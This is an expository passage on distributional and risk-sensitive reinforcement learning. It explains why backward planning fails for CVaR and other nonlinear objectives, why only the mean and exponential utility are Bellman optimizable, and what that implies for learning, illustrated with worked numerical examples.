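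Kastner and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions. Action a always gives a reward of 0, and action b gives 1 or −1 with equal chance. With γ = 1/2, the return from always choosing b is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, and its CVaR at the 10% level is −1.8. A model in which both actions always give 0 has the correct mean return for every policy, but an agent planning with it would rate a and b equally. They prove that such models are reliable only for objectives that depend on the mean alone.

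A model that gives the right return distribution for every policy is enough to evaluate policies under any risk measure. Learning such a model is generally impractical, so Kastner and colleagues match selected statistics of the distribution instead. A model that gives the right mean and second moment for every policy can correctly rank policies by the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It may still rank them incorrectly by CVaR, because the mean and second moment do not determine CVaR.

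In three small environments, planning for CVaR at 50% worked better with models that matched two moments than with models that matched only means. In option trading with 10,000 steps of experience, adding a statistic-matching model improved an existing risk-sensitive agent at CVaR levels below about 80%. The guarantees cover only stationary Markov policies, which may not include the best cautious policy.

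### Why distributional agents scored higher on Atari

Distributional agents became popular for a reason unrelated to caution: they scored better on average. Dabney and colleagues reported these results for 57 Atari games in 2018, with human performance as 100%:

| Agent | What it learns | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Mean return | 79% |
| C51 | Probabilities of 51 fixed returns | 178% |
| QR-DQN | A fixed set of quantiles | 193% |
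| IQN | Any requested quantile | 218% |

These scores are dated, but the improvement still needs an explanation. Apart from occasional random moves, all four agents chose the action with the highest mean return. Learning the full return distribution would not have changed those means if they had been calculated exactly, so the benefit must come from how neural networks learn from samples.

One idea was that predicting many quantiles gives the network useful extra tasks. Dabney and colleagues tested it by varying the number of quantiles IQN predicts in each update. More quantiles sped up early learning, as expected. But with only one quantile, which should have brought IQN close to DQN, IQN's long-run score on six games was still about three times DQN's.

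The loss function is a stronger candidate. DQN minimizes a squared error, whereas C51 uses a classifier's cross-entropy loss. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) kept the classifier but dropped the return distribution. Its preferred method, HL-Gauss, centers a narrow bell curve on the usual estimate of the mean return and trains the network to predict a histogram of that curve. A sure return of 50 and a coin toss between 0 and 100 therefore produce the same target. Compared with squared error, HL-Gauss roughly doubled scores when one network learned many Atari games, and it improved results in chess and robotic manipulation. The paper attributes the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and shifting targets. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári et al., 2025) adds a theoretical reason. Cross-entropy losses align better with absolute error,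 which limits the learned policy's shortfall more effectively than squared error does.

Learning the full distribution may help even an agent that maximizes only the mean return. In *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024) prove that fitting return distributions by maximum likelihood gives error bounds that tighten when the policy's return has little variance. In *Benefits of (Categorical) Distributional Loss*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split C51's target into a spike at the mean and a remainder, and argue that the remainder encourages the agent to explore states whose uncertainty it has not yet learned. When they trained on the remainder alone, scores on eight Atari games moved toward those of an ordinary agent as they assigned more of the target to the spike. This shows that the target's shape affects performance, but not that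 it has to match the true return distribution.

Another explanation applies to chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly. In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) prove that return distributions can vary smoothly between nearby states even when individual trajectories diverge. The proof assumes enough noise to smooth the transitions. They acknowledge that the means also vary smoothly in this case, so the advantage they propose is a training objective that is easier to optimize.

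*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar, 2026) provides the most direct test, comparing flow-matching critics trained on mean or distributional targets with the same network and settings. On four simulated control tasks, success rates were 52%, 86%, 72% and 94% with mean targets, and 30%, 74%, 72% and 94% with distributional targets. Modeling the return distribution therefore did not account for the good results, at least for this kind of critic. Together with the HL-Gauss results, this suggests that much of the original Atari gain came from the way the networks were trained rather than from information about risk.

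The Atari scores are not evidence about risk-sensitive control. They are averages, so an agent can raise its score while its worst games get worse. An agent that chooses actions by their mean return can also score well with badly estimated tails, since errors that leave the means unchanged do not affect its choices. Even if its distributions are accurate, they describe the returns of a policy that aims for the highest mean, not those of a more cautious policy.

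## Why exact return distributions do not yield the best policy

Planning backwards from the end of a task finds the best policy when the objective is the mean return. With most other objectives it can fail, even if the agent computes every return distribution exactly. At each state of the last step, the agent scores every action's return distribution by its objective and picks the best action. It then moves back one step, builds each action's return distribution assuming it will make those later choices, and again picks the best action, continuing until it reaches the start. Marthe (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*, calls this procedure distributional policy optimization.

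### Why the procedure works for the mean

The procedure settles the later choices without considering how the agent got there. That is harmless if a better continuation remains better in every larger plan that contains it. Between a later state and the start of the task, two things happen to a continuation's return distribution. Earlier rewards shift it, and chance mixes it with the distributions of the other states that the agent might have reached instead. The procedure therefore relies on two premises:

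- (a) If one continuation scores at least as well as another, it still does after the same reward is added to both.
- (b) If one continuation scores at least as well as another, it still does after chance mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third distribution.

Marthe and colleagues call (a) the translation property and (b) the independence property. The second is von Neumann and Morgenstern's disputed independence axiom, applied to return distributions. With discounting, the ranking must also stay the same when every return is multiplied by γ.

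Both premises hold for the mean by simple arithmetic. Adding a reward raises both means by the same amount, and mixing only scales the difference between them. If two continuations have means of 60 and 50 and the agent reaches the state with probability 0.3, choosing the better one raises the mean at the start by 3, whatever happens elsewhere.

If both premises hold, no policy scores higher than the procedure's, even one that uses the full history. To show this, we take any policy and any history that leads to its last decision, and replace its choice there with the procedure's, which scores at least as well on the return still to come. By (a), the new choice still scores at least as well once we add the reward collected along that history. By (b), it still does once we mix in all the other histories, so the replacement cannot lower the score of the whole policy. We repeat this for every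 history at the last step, then at each earlier step, working backward to the start. This turns the original policy into the procedure's without ever lowering its score.

Bellman's principle of optimality, which Marthe quotes, expresses the same idea. After the first decision of an optimal policy, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the resulting state.

If one action's return is at least as high as another's at every quantile, the agent can discard the other action under any objective that never scores a distribution lower for having higher returns, because adding rewards and mixing states do not change this ordering. When neither distribution is at least as high at every quantile, the choice depends on the objective. For example, a sure return of 40 is better than a coin flip between 0 and 100 in the lower half of outcomes but worse in the upper half.

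Marthe and colleagues proved that the procedure needs both premises. They showed how to turn any gambles that violate either premise into a two-step task in which the procedure picks the wrong action.

### Adding a reward can reverse the choice

Suppose the first step gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal chance, whatever the agent does. The agent reaches the same state either way, and there it chooses between a sure 40 and a coin flip between 0 and 100. The objective is the expected square root of the total undiscounted reward.

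| Reward from the first step | Expected utility of the sure 40 | Expected utility of the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √40 = 6.32 | (√0 + √100) / 2 = 5 |
| 100 | √140 = 11.83 | (√100 + √200) / 2 = 12.07 |

The agent should choose the safe option after collecting 0 and the coin flip after collecting 100, because it becomes less risk-averse as its total grows. The coin flip is worth as much as a certain 25 to an agent with nothing, and as much as a certain 45.7 or so to an agent that already has 100. The agent's preference switches from the safe option to the coin flip when it has collected 22.5.

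Averaging over the first step gives the value of each policy from the start:

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always safe | 9.08 |
| Always risky | 8.54 |
| Safe after 0, risky after 100 | 9.20 |
| Risky after 0, safe after 100 | 8.42 |

No Markov policy can achieve an expected utility of 9.20, because the agent is in the same state at the same time step after either reward. Randomizing does not help. If the agent takes the coin flip with probability p regardless of the past, its expected utility is 9.08 − 0.54p, which is highest at p = 0. A Markov policy that takes the coin flip half the time has the same mean return as the best policy, 95, but its expected utility is only 8.81.

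The backward procedure compares only the future returns, 6.32 against 5, and selects the safe action. This is the best Markov policy in this example, so the loss comes entirely from the policy's lack of memory.

Now suppose the first step always pays 100. The agent has no varying outcome to remember, so a Markov policy is optimal. That policy takes the coin flip, which has an expected utility of 12.07, against 11.83 for the sure 40. The procedure still compares 6.32 with 5 and selects the sure 40. Restricting the agent to Markov policies is therefore not the only source of error. The procedure also applies the utility function to future reward alone, leaving out the reward already received.

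Marthe gives an example where both errors occur together. The objective is the expected cube of the return, which makes the agent risk-seeking about gains and risk-averse about losses. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that yields 1 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Taken alone, the gamble has an expected cube of −1/3, so the procedure selects the sure 0. But after a reward of 1, the expected cube of the total return is 8/3 with the gamble and 1 with the sure option. Measured from the start, always choosing the sure 0 scores 1/2, always gambling scores 7/6, and gambling only after a reward of 1 scores 4/3. The procedure therefore selects the worse of the two deterministic Markov policies, and the best policy is not Markov because its choice depends on the first reward.

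Being able to compute a quantity step by step is not enough either. The mean and second moment form a closed set, but Marthe points out that to maximize the second moment, the agent would need one continuation that maximizes both, and there may not be one. For example, a coin flip between 0 and 8 has a higher second moment than a sure 5 (32 against 25) but a lower mean (4 against 5). After a reward of 10, the order reverses, because the second moment of the total is 225 with the sure 5 and 212 with the coin flip.

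In practice, agents often lack the information this kind of choice requires. When Bellemare and colleagues trained C51 on the Atari game Pong, its predicted return distribution had two peaks because it could not predict exactly when a reward would arrive. Its input did not include past rewards, so it went on predicting the reward even after receiving it. This made little difference to an agent maximizing its mean score, but an agent with a square-root utility would need input showing whether it had already received the reward.

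### Mixing next states can reverse the choice

Past rewards do not change how CVaR ranks the options, because adding 100 to every outcome raises the CVaR of each option by exactly 100. Premise (a) therefore holds for CVaR, but premise (b) fails.

Suppose an agent judges its options by CVaR at 50%, the average of the worst half of outcomes. It arrives at a state where it can take a sure 10 or a coin flip between 0 and 100. The coin flip's CVaR is 0, so the agent prefers the sure 10. But suppose it reaches this state only half the time and otherwise receives 1,000. From the start, planning to take the sure 10 gives 10 or 1,000 with equal chance, so the CVaR is 10. Planning to flip the coin gives 0, 100 or 1,000 with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The worst half consists of the zeros and the hundreds, so the CVaR is 50.

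The two calculations average over different sets of runs. Calculated from the start, the worst half of all runs is the half in which the agent reaches the choice, so comparing the options by CVaR at 50% is the same as comparing their means, 10 and 50. Once the agent reaches the choice, it considers only the worst half of those runs, which is a quarter of all runs.

The better plan depends on what the other branch pays:

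| Payment on the other branch | CVaR at 50% from the start, sure 10 | CVaR at 50% from the start, coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 |

If the other branch pays −1,000, it makes up the entire worst half of outcomes and the choice makes no difference. For payments between 0 and 20 the sure 10 is better, and above 20 the coin flip is better. In all of these cases, the agent has collected nothing when it faces the choice. Its best action depends on a payment from a path it did not take, and the return distributions of its two actions do not include that payment.

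The loss can be arbitrarily large. If heads gave a reward of 1,000 instead of 100, the agent would still take the sure 10 on arrival. Its CVaR from the start would be 10 when it could have been 500. More accurate distributions would not help, since the agent's are already exact.

Other objectives based on ranking outcomes have the same problem. In an example from Marthe, an agent wants the highest possible 25% quantile of its return. With probability 2/3 it receives 1 and has no decision to make. Otherwise it chooses between a sure 0.5 and a coin flip between 0 and 1. When the agent has to choose, the sure 0.5 looks better because its 25% quantile is 0.5, while the coin flip's is 0. Viewed from the start, however, the coin flip leaves only a 1/6 chance of getting 0, so the 25% quantile of the whole return is 1, compared with 0.5 for the sure option.

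Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026), in *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk*, trace the difficulty to the way a distorted expectation weights each outcome by its rank among all the returns a policy can produce. Changing the action in one state changes the ranks of its outcomes, which can also change the weights on outcomes from other states. Expected utility weights outcomes by their probabilities alone, so it always satisfies premise (b), however curved the utility function is.

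Premise (b) is still needed when the agent can see its accumulated reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues study such agents and call their version of the premise indifference to mixtures. They prove that for any objective without this property, there is a task in which an agent can start with return distributions that are optimal from every state, choose greedily with respect to them, and end up with a policy that is not optimal.

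Square-root utility thus satisfies only (b), and CVaR only (a). Without discounting, the mean and exponential utility are essentially the only continuous objectives that satisfy both (see the next section).

### Time inconsistency

At the start, the CVaR agent plans to flip the coin, but when it arrives, it prefers the sure 10, even though it knew all along that it might reach this state and what its options there would be. This is called time inconsistency, which means that the plan an agent prefers at the start differs from the one it prefers later on the same path.

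*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) formally defines a preference as time-inconsistent if the action an agent plans at one time for some future state ever differs from the action it would plan for that same state at a later time. One cause is an objective that is nonlinear in the probabilities, such as a penalty on variance or a distortion of the probabilities. Another is discounting that does not shrink rewards by a constant factor per step.

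By this test, an agent with a square-root utility is consistent as long as it keeps track of its past rewards. Before the first step, it plans to take the coin flip if it receives 100, and it still prefers the flip after receiving the 100. Its expected utility is linear in the probabilities even though u is curved. It becomes inconsistent only if it evaluates the options without counting the 100. A later section shows how adding the accumulated reward to the state provides this missing information.

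The CVaR agent has this information, including the fact that it has received 0, but its preference still changes on arrival. Someone therefore has to decide which of its two preferences should count.

Economists have studied this decision since Strotz in 1955. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) credits him with two ways of handling it. Under precommitment, the agent adopts the plan that is best at the start and follows it even if it later prefers something else. A sophisticated agent expects its later self to act on its own preferences, and chooses the best current action given that. In the example, precommitment means flipping the coin, for a CVaR of 50. The sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the sure 10, so it expects a CVaR of 10. At the start, it would pay up to 40 for a device that forced it to flip the coin.

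The backward procedure treats later choices as fixed at each state, so it produces the sophisticated agent's plan. This policy has a coherent interpretation, but it does not have the best CVaR of the whole return.

Both approaches have advantages. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) favors consistent plans because a plan that is optimal at the start may no longer look optimal when someone reassesses it along the way. This matters when an agent acts for a person who can object. But a program can commit more easily than a person because its designer can fix the whole policy before it runs. If the stated goal is the CVaR of the whole return, the precommitted plan is best by definition. Mirzanejad and colleagues call such planning resolute.

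Changing the CVaR level along the way can reconcile the two preferences in the example, where an agent that starts with CVaR at 50% should use CVaR at 100%, the plain mean, once it reaches the choice. The agent could then choose its action from the state and this adjusted level, but *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that no single rule of this kind works for every starting level. In the paper's example, agents that start at 25%, 50% and 75% would each have to take a different action in the same state when their adjusted level is 50%, but a rule based only on the state and the level would assign all three the same action.

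Another response is to replace the original objective with one that is consistent by design. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) requires that if two plans cost the same now and one is never riskier than the other from the next step on, that plan must not be riskier now. This requirement combines premises (a) and (b). Under a few basic assumptions, only measures that apply a one-step risk measure again at every step meet it.

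When CVaR at 50% is applied at every step, the coin flip scores 0 at the state where the agent makes its choice. One step earlier, the values are 0 and 1,000, and the worst half is again 0. But if the agent learned the result of the coin flip at the beginning, the same plan would score 50, even though its total return would have the same distribution. Applying CVaR at every step stops the agent's preferences from changing along the way. However, the score may then depend on the timing of the rewards and not only on the distribution of the return, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) identifies as one of the main drawbacks of the approach.

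### An unstable update, even for the mean

An agent can maximize its mean return by choosing greedily, but its return distributions can still be unstable while it learns. To find the best policy, it replaces the fixed policy in the distributional Bellman operator with a greedy one, so the update uses the return distribution of the action with the highest mean at each next state. Bellemare and colleagues call the result a distributional Bellman optimality operator. They proved that, unlike the operator for a fixed policy, it is not a contraction on the distributions, although the means still converge as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

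Their example, rescaled here, has two states and no discounting. The first state leads to the second, where one action returns a sure 0 and the other returns 101 or −99 with equal chance. The risky action has a mean of 1, so it is optimal. Suppose the agent's estimates are all correct except that it expects the risky action to return 99 or −101. The Wasserstein distance between this estimate and the true distribution is only 2. But the estimated mean is −1, so the agent prefers the sure 0, and the next update assigns that return to the first state. The first state's estimate is then at a distance of 100 from its true distribution. The same update reduces the largest error in the means from 2 to 1.

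Here the next update corrects the error. When actions tie for the highest mean, however, the estimates may never converge. If the risky action returns 100 or −100, both actions have a mean of 0 and both are optimal. Bellemare and colleagues describe a rule that breaks the tie using the current estimate at the first state. It chooses the risky action if that estimate is a certain return of 0, and the safe action otherwise. The estimate then alternates forever between the two distributions. Its mean is always correct, but its CVaR at 50% jumps between 0 and −100, so the risk measured from the agent's return distribution changes with every update.

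The rule is contrived, but the difficulty is general. All optimal policies have the same mean return, but their return distributions can differ, so the updates often have no single optimal distribution to approach. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states and actions, the estimates approach the set of distributions that optimal policies can produce, including policies that switch between optimal rules over time. Breaking ties in a fixed order gives the operator a unique fixed point. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, a single backward pass avoids the problem.

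When the objective is the mean, an agent can break ties between equally good actions either way without lowering its expected return. With other objectives, repeated ties can lead to a very poor policy in a task that has no last step. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example where the agent can stop and collect a reward of 1 or wait and receive nothing, with a discount factor γ below 1. Its objective is to maximize the probability of a positive return. Stopping after n steps of waiting returns γⁿ, which is positive however large n is. If the agent assumes that it will stop at the next step, waiting once more is therefore as good as stopping now. An agent that breaks every such tie in favor of waiting never stops, and its return is 0.

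An agent that maximized its mean return would not face this tie, because each step of waiting reduces the return by a factor of γ. The trouble comes from the objective's jump at a return of 0. A return of γⁿ can be as close to 0 as we like, yet the probability of a positive return is 1 when the return is γⁿ and 0 when it is exactly 0. For discounted tasks without a fixed end, the guarantees of Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore also require the objective to change by at most a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance between return distributions.

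## Which objectives can be optimized by choosing greedily at each state

Backward planning works for the mean because adding the same reward to two options does not change how the mean ranks them (the translation property), and neither does mixing both with the same third distribution (the independence property). In 2023, Marthe and colleagues found that the exponential utilities are the only other family of objectives with both properties.

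Their theorem covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They call an objective Bellman optimizable if the backward procedure finds an optimal policy for it in every such task, from every state and time step. Among objectives that vary continuously with the return distribution (in Wasserstein distance), only the mean and exponential utility pass this test. Two objectives that rank all distributions in the same order count as one. An agent can therefore maximize either the expected utility, −E[exp(−kG)], or the certainty equivalent,

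C(G) = −(1/k) ln E[exp(−kG)].

The agent is cautious if k is positive and risk-seeking if k is negative. As k approaches zero, C approaches the mean. Many papers call C the entropic risk measure and write λ or β for −k. For a normally distributed return with mean μ and variance σ², C equals μ + λσ²/2. Marthe and colleagues omit the 2, but a follow-up by Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, gives the correct formula.

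### Why only the mean and exponential utility qualify

In the first step of the proof, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that any continuous objective satisfying independence ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function u. This already rules out CVaR and every other distorted expectation except the mean.

The second step uses translation to find out which u are possible. Let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between 0 and h, so that the agent is indifferent between the flip and a sure φ(h). It must remain indifferent when the same amount x is added to every outcome:

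½u(x) + ½u(x + h) = u(x + φ(h)) for every x and h.

Square-root utility fails this test, because a coin flip between 0 and 100 is worth more to an agent that already has 100. To find the functions that pass, we differentiate both sides twice with respect to h and then set h to zero. A coin flip between 0 and a tiny h is worth about half of h, so φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) = ½. What remains is

u″(x) = 4φ″(0) u′(x).

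The Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, is therefore the same at every x. If it is zero, u is linear and the agent maximizes the mean. If it is a nonzero constant k, u is an exponential with coefficient k, apart from an added constant and a scale factor. The derivation assumes that u is smooth, and Marthe and colleagues cover other continuous functions with a one-line approximation argument.

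Exponential utility has both properties. Adding a reward c to the return G multiplies E[exp(−kG)] by exp(−kc) for every option, and mixing options averages their expectations.

Each of the other common objectives lacks one of the properties:

| Objective | Order survives an added reward | Order survives mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Yes |
| Square-root utility | No | Yes |
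| Second and higher moments | No | Yes |
| CVaR below 100% | Yes | No |
| Quantiles | Yes | No |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | Yes | No |

The theorem does not apply to quantiles, because they can jump when the distribution changes slightly. But quantiles also violate independence, which the backward procedure requires whether or not the objective is continuous.

Choosing greedily at each state fails when the objective penalizes variance, because variance depends on how far apart the branches' mean returns are. Suppose an agent maximizes the mean return minus 0.01 times the variance. A sure 40 scores 40 and a coin flip between 0 and 100 scores 50 − 25 = 25, so the agent prefers the sure 40. Now suppose it faces this choice only half the time and otherwise receives 1,000. Evaluated from the start, the plan with the sure 40 scores −1,784 and the plan with the coin flip scores about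 −1,744. The coin flip is now better, partly because its higher mean is closer to 1,000, which reduces the variance between the branches.

An agent can calculate every quantity in the table from a policy's return distribution, but the backward procedure has no information about past rewards or the branches the agent did not reach.

### The exponential Bellman equation

For exponential utility, planning requires only one number for each state, action and time step. Write W(x, a) for the lowest value of E[exp(−kZ)] that the agent can achieve after taking action a in state x, where Z is the return from that point and k is positive. As in the recursion for a fixed policy, the immediate reward contributes a factor exp(−kR). This factor is positive, and the agent can no longer change it when it reaches the next state. The best it can do there is to minimize the other factor:

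W(x, a) = E[exp(−kR) · min over a′ of W(X′, a′)],

with W = 1 after the last step. Howard and Matheson introduced this kind of recursion in 1972. Writing Q(x, a) = −(1/k) ln W(x, a) converts it back into units of reward:

Q(x, a) = −(1/k) ln E[exp(−k(R + max over a′ of Q(X′, a′)))].

Q is the certainty equivalent of the sum of the immediate reward and the best value at the next state. The ordinary Bellman equation has the same form, with the mean in place of the certainty equivalent. The agent does not need to randomize, because randomizing makes W an average over actions, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest term.

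Taking certainty equivalents step by step therefore gives the same result as taking one certainty equivalent of the whole return. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (Liang and Luo, 2024) calls this the tower property and shows that it implies independence. CVaR lacks the tower property, so applying CVaR at every step changes the objective.

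In the earlier choice between a sure 40 and a coin flip between 0 and 100, W at k = 0.01 is 0.670 for the sure 40 and 0.684 for the coin flip. Lower is better, so the agent takes the sure 40. If it has already received 100, both values shrink by the same factor, to 0.247 and 0.252, so its choice stays the same. Whatever the agent already holds, it values the coin flip the same as a sure 37.99. At k = 0.005, the agent is less cautious and values the coin flip the same as a sure 43.81, so it always takes the flip. The preference switches at a k of about 0.0082.

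In the earlier two-step task, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal probability, and this choice follows. At k = 0.01, the first reward is worth 37.99 and the choice is worth 40, so the whole task is worth 77.99. An agent that remembered the first reward could not do better.

An agent that does not know the probabilities can learn W from experience with a version of Q-learning, a standard method that updates its estimates after every step. Marthe and colleagues credit this version to Borkar. After taking action a in state x, receiving a reward r and moving to x′, the agent makes the update

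W(x, a) ← (1 − α) W(x, a) + α exp(−kr) · min over a′ of W(x′, a′),

where the step size α lies between 0 and 1. The agent has to average the exponentials and take the logarithm afterwards. For returns of 0 and 100 at k = 0.01, the exponentials are 1 and 0.368. Their average is 0.684, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 37.99. If the agent instead converted each sample into a certainty equivalent and then averaged, it would get 50, the ordinary mean. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, develop another solution for a discounted problem. Their agent learns Q directly but keeps a second, faster-moving estimate of the expectation inside the logarithm.

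### What the distribution adds

Marthe and colleagues conclude that distributional reinforcement learning does not enlarge the set of objectives that an agent can optimize exactly by planning backwards on states. The only two such objectives, the mean and exponential utility, need only classical methods. They see the benefits of the distributional approach in approximate evaluation of measures such as CVaR, more stable learning with neural networks, and better exploration. The first benefit follows from their error bounds. For the other two, they rely on earlier experiments, and better training may explain much of the improvement in such experiments.

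Liang and Luo's algorithms illustrate the conclusion, although their paper argues for the distributional approach. The algorithms learn return distributions while maximizing exponential utility in an unknown environment. The measure of success is regret, the total shortfall in certainty equivalent compared with the best policy over K episodes. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order

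((exp(|k|H) − 1) / |k|) · H · √(S²AK),

ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the bound that Fei and colleagues had proved in 2021 for an algorithm without distributions.

In a small simulated task with five steps and k = 1.1, the distributional algorithms had less regret than Fei and colleagues' algorithm over 10,000 episodes. However, Liang and Luo prove that the most successful distributional algorithm always chooses the same policies as an algorithm that stores only W. To save memory, they also designed versions that represent each return distribution by two possible returns, zero and the maximum. They set the probability of the maximum to keep the exponential utility correct, so representing each distribution again amounts to storing one number.

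The lower regret came from how the algorithms explore. To encourage exploration, they treat rarely tried actions as better than the data suggest. Fei and colleagues' algorithm adds a bonus to its estimates, while Liang and Luo's best algorithm assumes the most favorable transition probabilities consistent with the data. Liang and Luo's estimates are less exaggerated as a result, so their algorithm wastes fewer episodes on poor actions.

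### Why strong caution is hard to learn

With ten steps, the factor (exp(|k|H) − 1)/|k| in the regret bound rises from about 17 at k = 0.1 to about 22,000 at k = 1. Liang and Luo prove that exponential growth is unavoidable for risk-seeking agents, though their lower bound has H/6 in the exponent instead of H. They recommend keeping |k| on the order of 1/H, which removes the exponential dependence on the number of steps.

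Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, obtain a more precise result for both caution and risk seeking. They show that the number of episodes an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy grows as exp(|k|G), where G is the largest total reward possible in an episode. Their algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors when the required accuracy is high. Earlier upper bounds grew as exp(2|k|H). If G = H and |k|H = 10, the exponential factor falls from about 485 million to about 22,000.

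Rare failures make learning difficult for a cautious agent. Suppose k = 1 and a policy returns 10, except for a 1-in-22,000 chance of returning 0. This chance of failure lowers the mean by less than 0.001, but it lowers the certainty equivalent from 10 to 9.3. The agent cannot learn this without observing the failure, which takes about 22,000 episodes on average.

For tasks that continue indefinitely, the usual objective is the long-run average cost per step under exponential utility. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (Mirza, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the first guarantees for learning in this setting from finite experience without a model of the environment. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², but the other factors depend on the task and may be large.

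### The cost of constant risk aversion

Exponential utility makes planning easy because the agent ignores what it already has, but ignoring it is often unrealistic. With a risk-aversion coefficient of k = 0.01, the agent would accept about 38 units for certain in place of a coin flip between 0 and 100, which averages 50, whether it already had nothing or a million.

It also gives strange results for large gambles. A coin flip between 0 and a prize is never worth more than (ln 2)/k, however large the prize. At k = 0.01 this limit is 69.3, so the agent would prefer a sure 70 to an even chance of a billion. Lowering k to 0.000082 makes a coin flip between 0 and 10,000 worth a more plausible 4,000, but a coin flip between 0 and 100 is then worth 49.9, so the agent is nearly risk-neutral at that scale. No single k gives moderate caution at both scales. The value of k also depends on the unit of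 reward, so switching from dollars to cents means dividing k by 100.

k can also be interpreted as distrust of the stated probabilities. Mirza and colleagues describe an equivalence between exponential utility and planning against an adversary who can change the probabilities but incurs a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities, divided by k. For the coin flip at k = 0.01, the adversary lowers the chance of winning 100 from 50% to 27%. The mean falls to 26.9, and adding the penalty of 11.1 gives 37.99 again (after rounding). This interpretation may be a better reason to use exponential utility, but it doesn't change how the agent ranks gambles.

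Marthe, Bounan and colleagues use exponential utility to search for policies that do well on more familiar measures. As k varies, the best policy changes only a finite number of times. Their algorithm finds these policies and their return distributions, up to a chosen precision, and then picks the one that scores best on the measure of interest. This approach is plausible because, for any positive k, the CVaR at level α is at least the certainty equivalent minus ln(1/α)/k.

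They tested the method on a simulated shop that decides how much stock to order at each of ten steps. The search produced 20 policies. The table gives the CVaR at 5% and the chance that the return is no more than a quarter of the best achievable mean:

| Method | CVaR at 5% | Chance of a very low return, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 20 exponential policies | 32.54 | 12.6 |
| Policy with the highest mean | 31.45 | 111 |
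| Risk measure applied again at every step | 30.00 | 1,540 |
| Best policy with memory of past rewards | Not reported | 0.63 |

Return distributions let the agent compare the same 20 policies on any measure without planning again. But none of these policies depends on past rewards, and the best policy that does depend on them is 20 times less likely to end with a very low return. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues note that this gap can become insignificant in tasks where rewards are rare.

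### Tasks with reward only at the end

An objective is not Bellman optimizable if the backward procedure fails in even one task, but the procedure may still work in many others. The theorem also does not measure how much is lost when the procedure fails. In the earlier square-root example, the loss was small (9.08 instead of 9.20). The theorem applies to the states as given, so it does not rule out including the accumulated reward in the state.

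If the only reward arrives at the end of a task with a fixed number of steps, the agent can optimize any expected utility greedily. It has never collected anything when it makes a choice, so the translation property is unnecessary, and every expected utility has the independence property. Write U(x) for the highest expected utility achievable from state x. After the last step, U is the utility of the final reward, and before that

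U(x) = max over a of E[U(X′)].

When the only reward r comes at the end, maximizing the expected utility E[u(r)] is an ordinary MDP with u(r) as the final reward. For example, an agent that plays a game for a single prize can maximize the expected square root of its winnings with any standard method.

CVaR still fails in tasks where all payments come at the end, because it does not satisfy independence. The earlier CVaR example was such a task, and the agent chose the wrong action on arrival.

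### Exponential utility with discounting

With discounting, exponential utility no longer passes the test, and only the mean remains. The agent can still optimize exponential utility by working backwards, but it has to use a different coefficient at each step. Number the steps from 0, and let G_h be the return from step h, discounted back to that step. It contributes γʰG_h to the total return, so its factor in the exponential utility is

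exp(−kγʰG_h).

At step h the agent should therefore choose as if its coefficient were kγʰ. Marthe and colleagues print the exponent with the opposite sign, γ⁻ʰ, which would make the agent more cautious over time instead of less. At γ = 0.9 and k = 0.01, the correct coefficient at step 10 is 0.0035, while their formula gives 0.029.

Suppose the agent chooses between the sure 40 and the coin flip at some step and is paid at that step. At γ = 0.9 and k = 0.01, its coefficient is 0.01 at step 0, 0.009 at step 1 and 0.0081 at step 2. The coin flip is better when the coefficient is below about 0.0082, so the agent takes the sure 40 at steps 0 and 1 and the coin flip from step 2 onward. It needs to know the time step but not its past rewards, because past rewards still multiply the utility of every option by the same factor.

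In a task without a fixed end, this would require a separate calculation for each of infinitely many coefficients. Jaquette showed in 1976 that some optimal policy stops changing after a finite number of steps. But as Thoppe and colleagues point out, that number depends on features of the task that the agent usually does not know. Some planning methods use a cutoff and maximize the mean from then on, ignoring the small remaining risk aversion.

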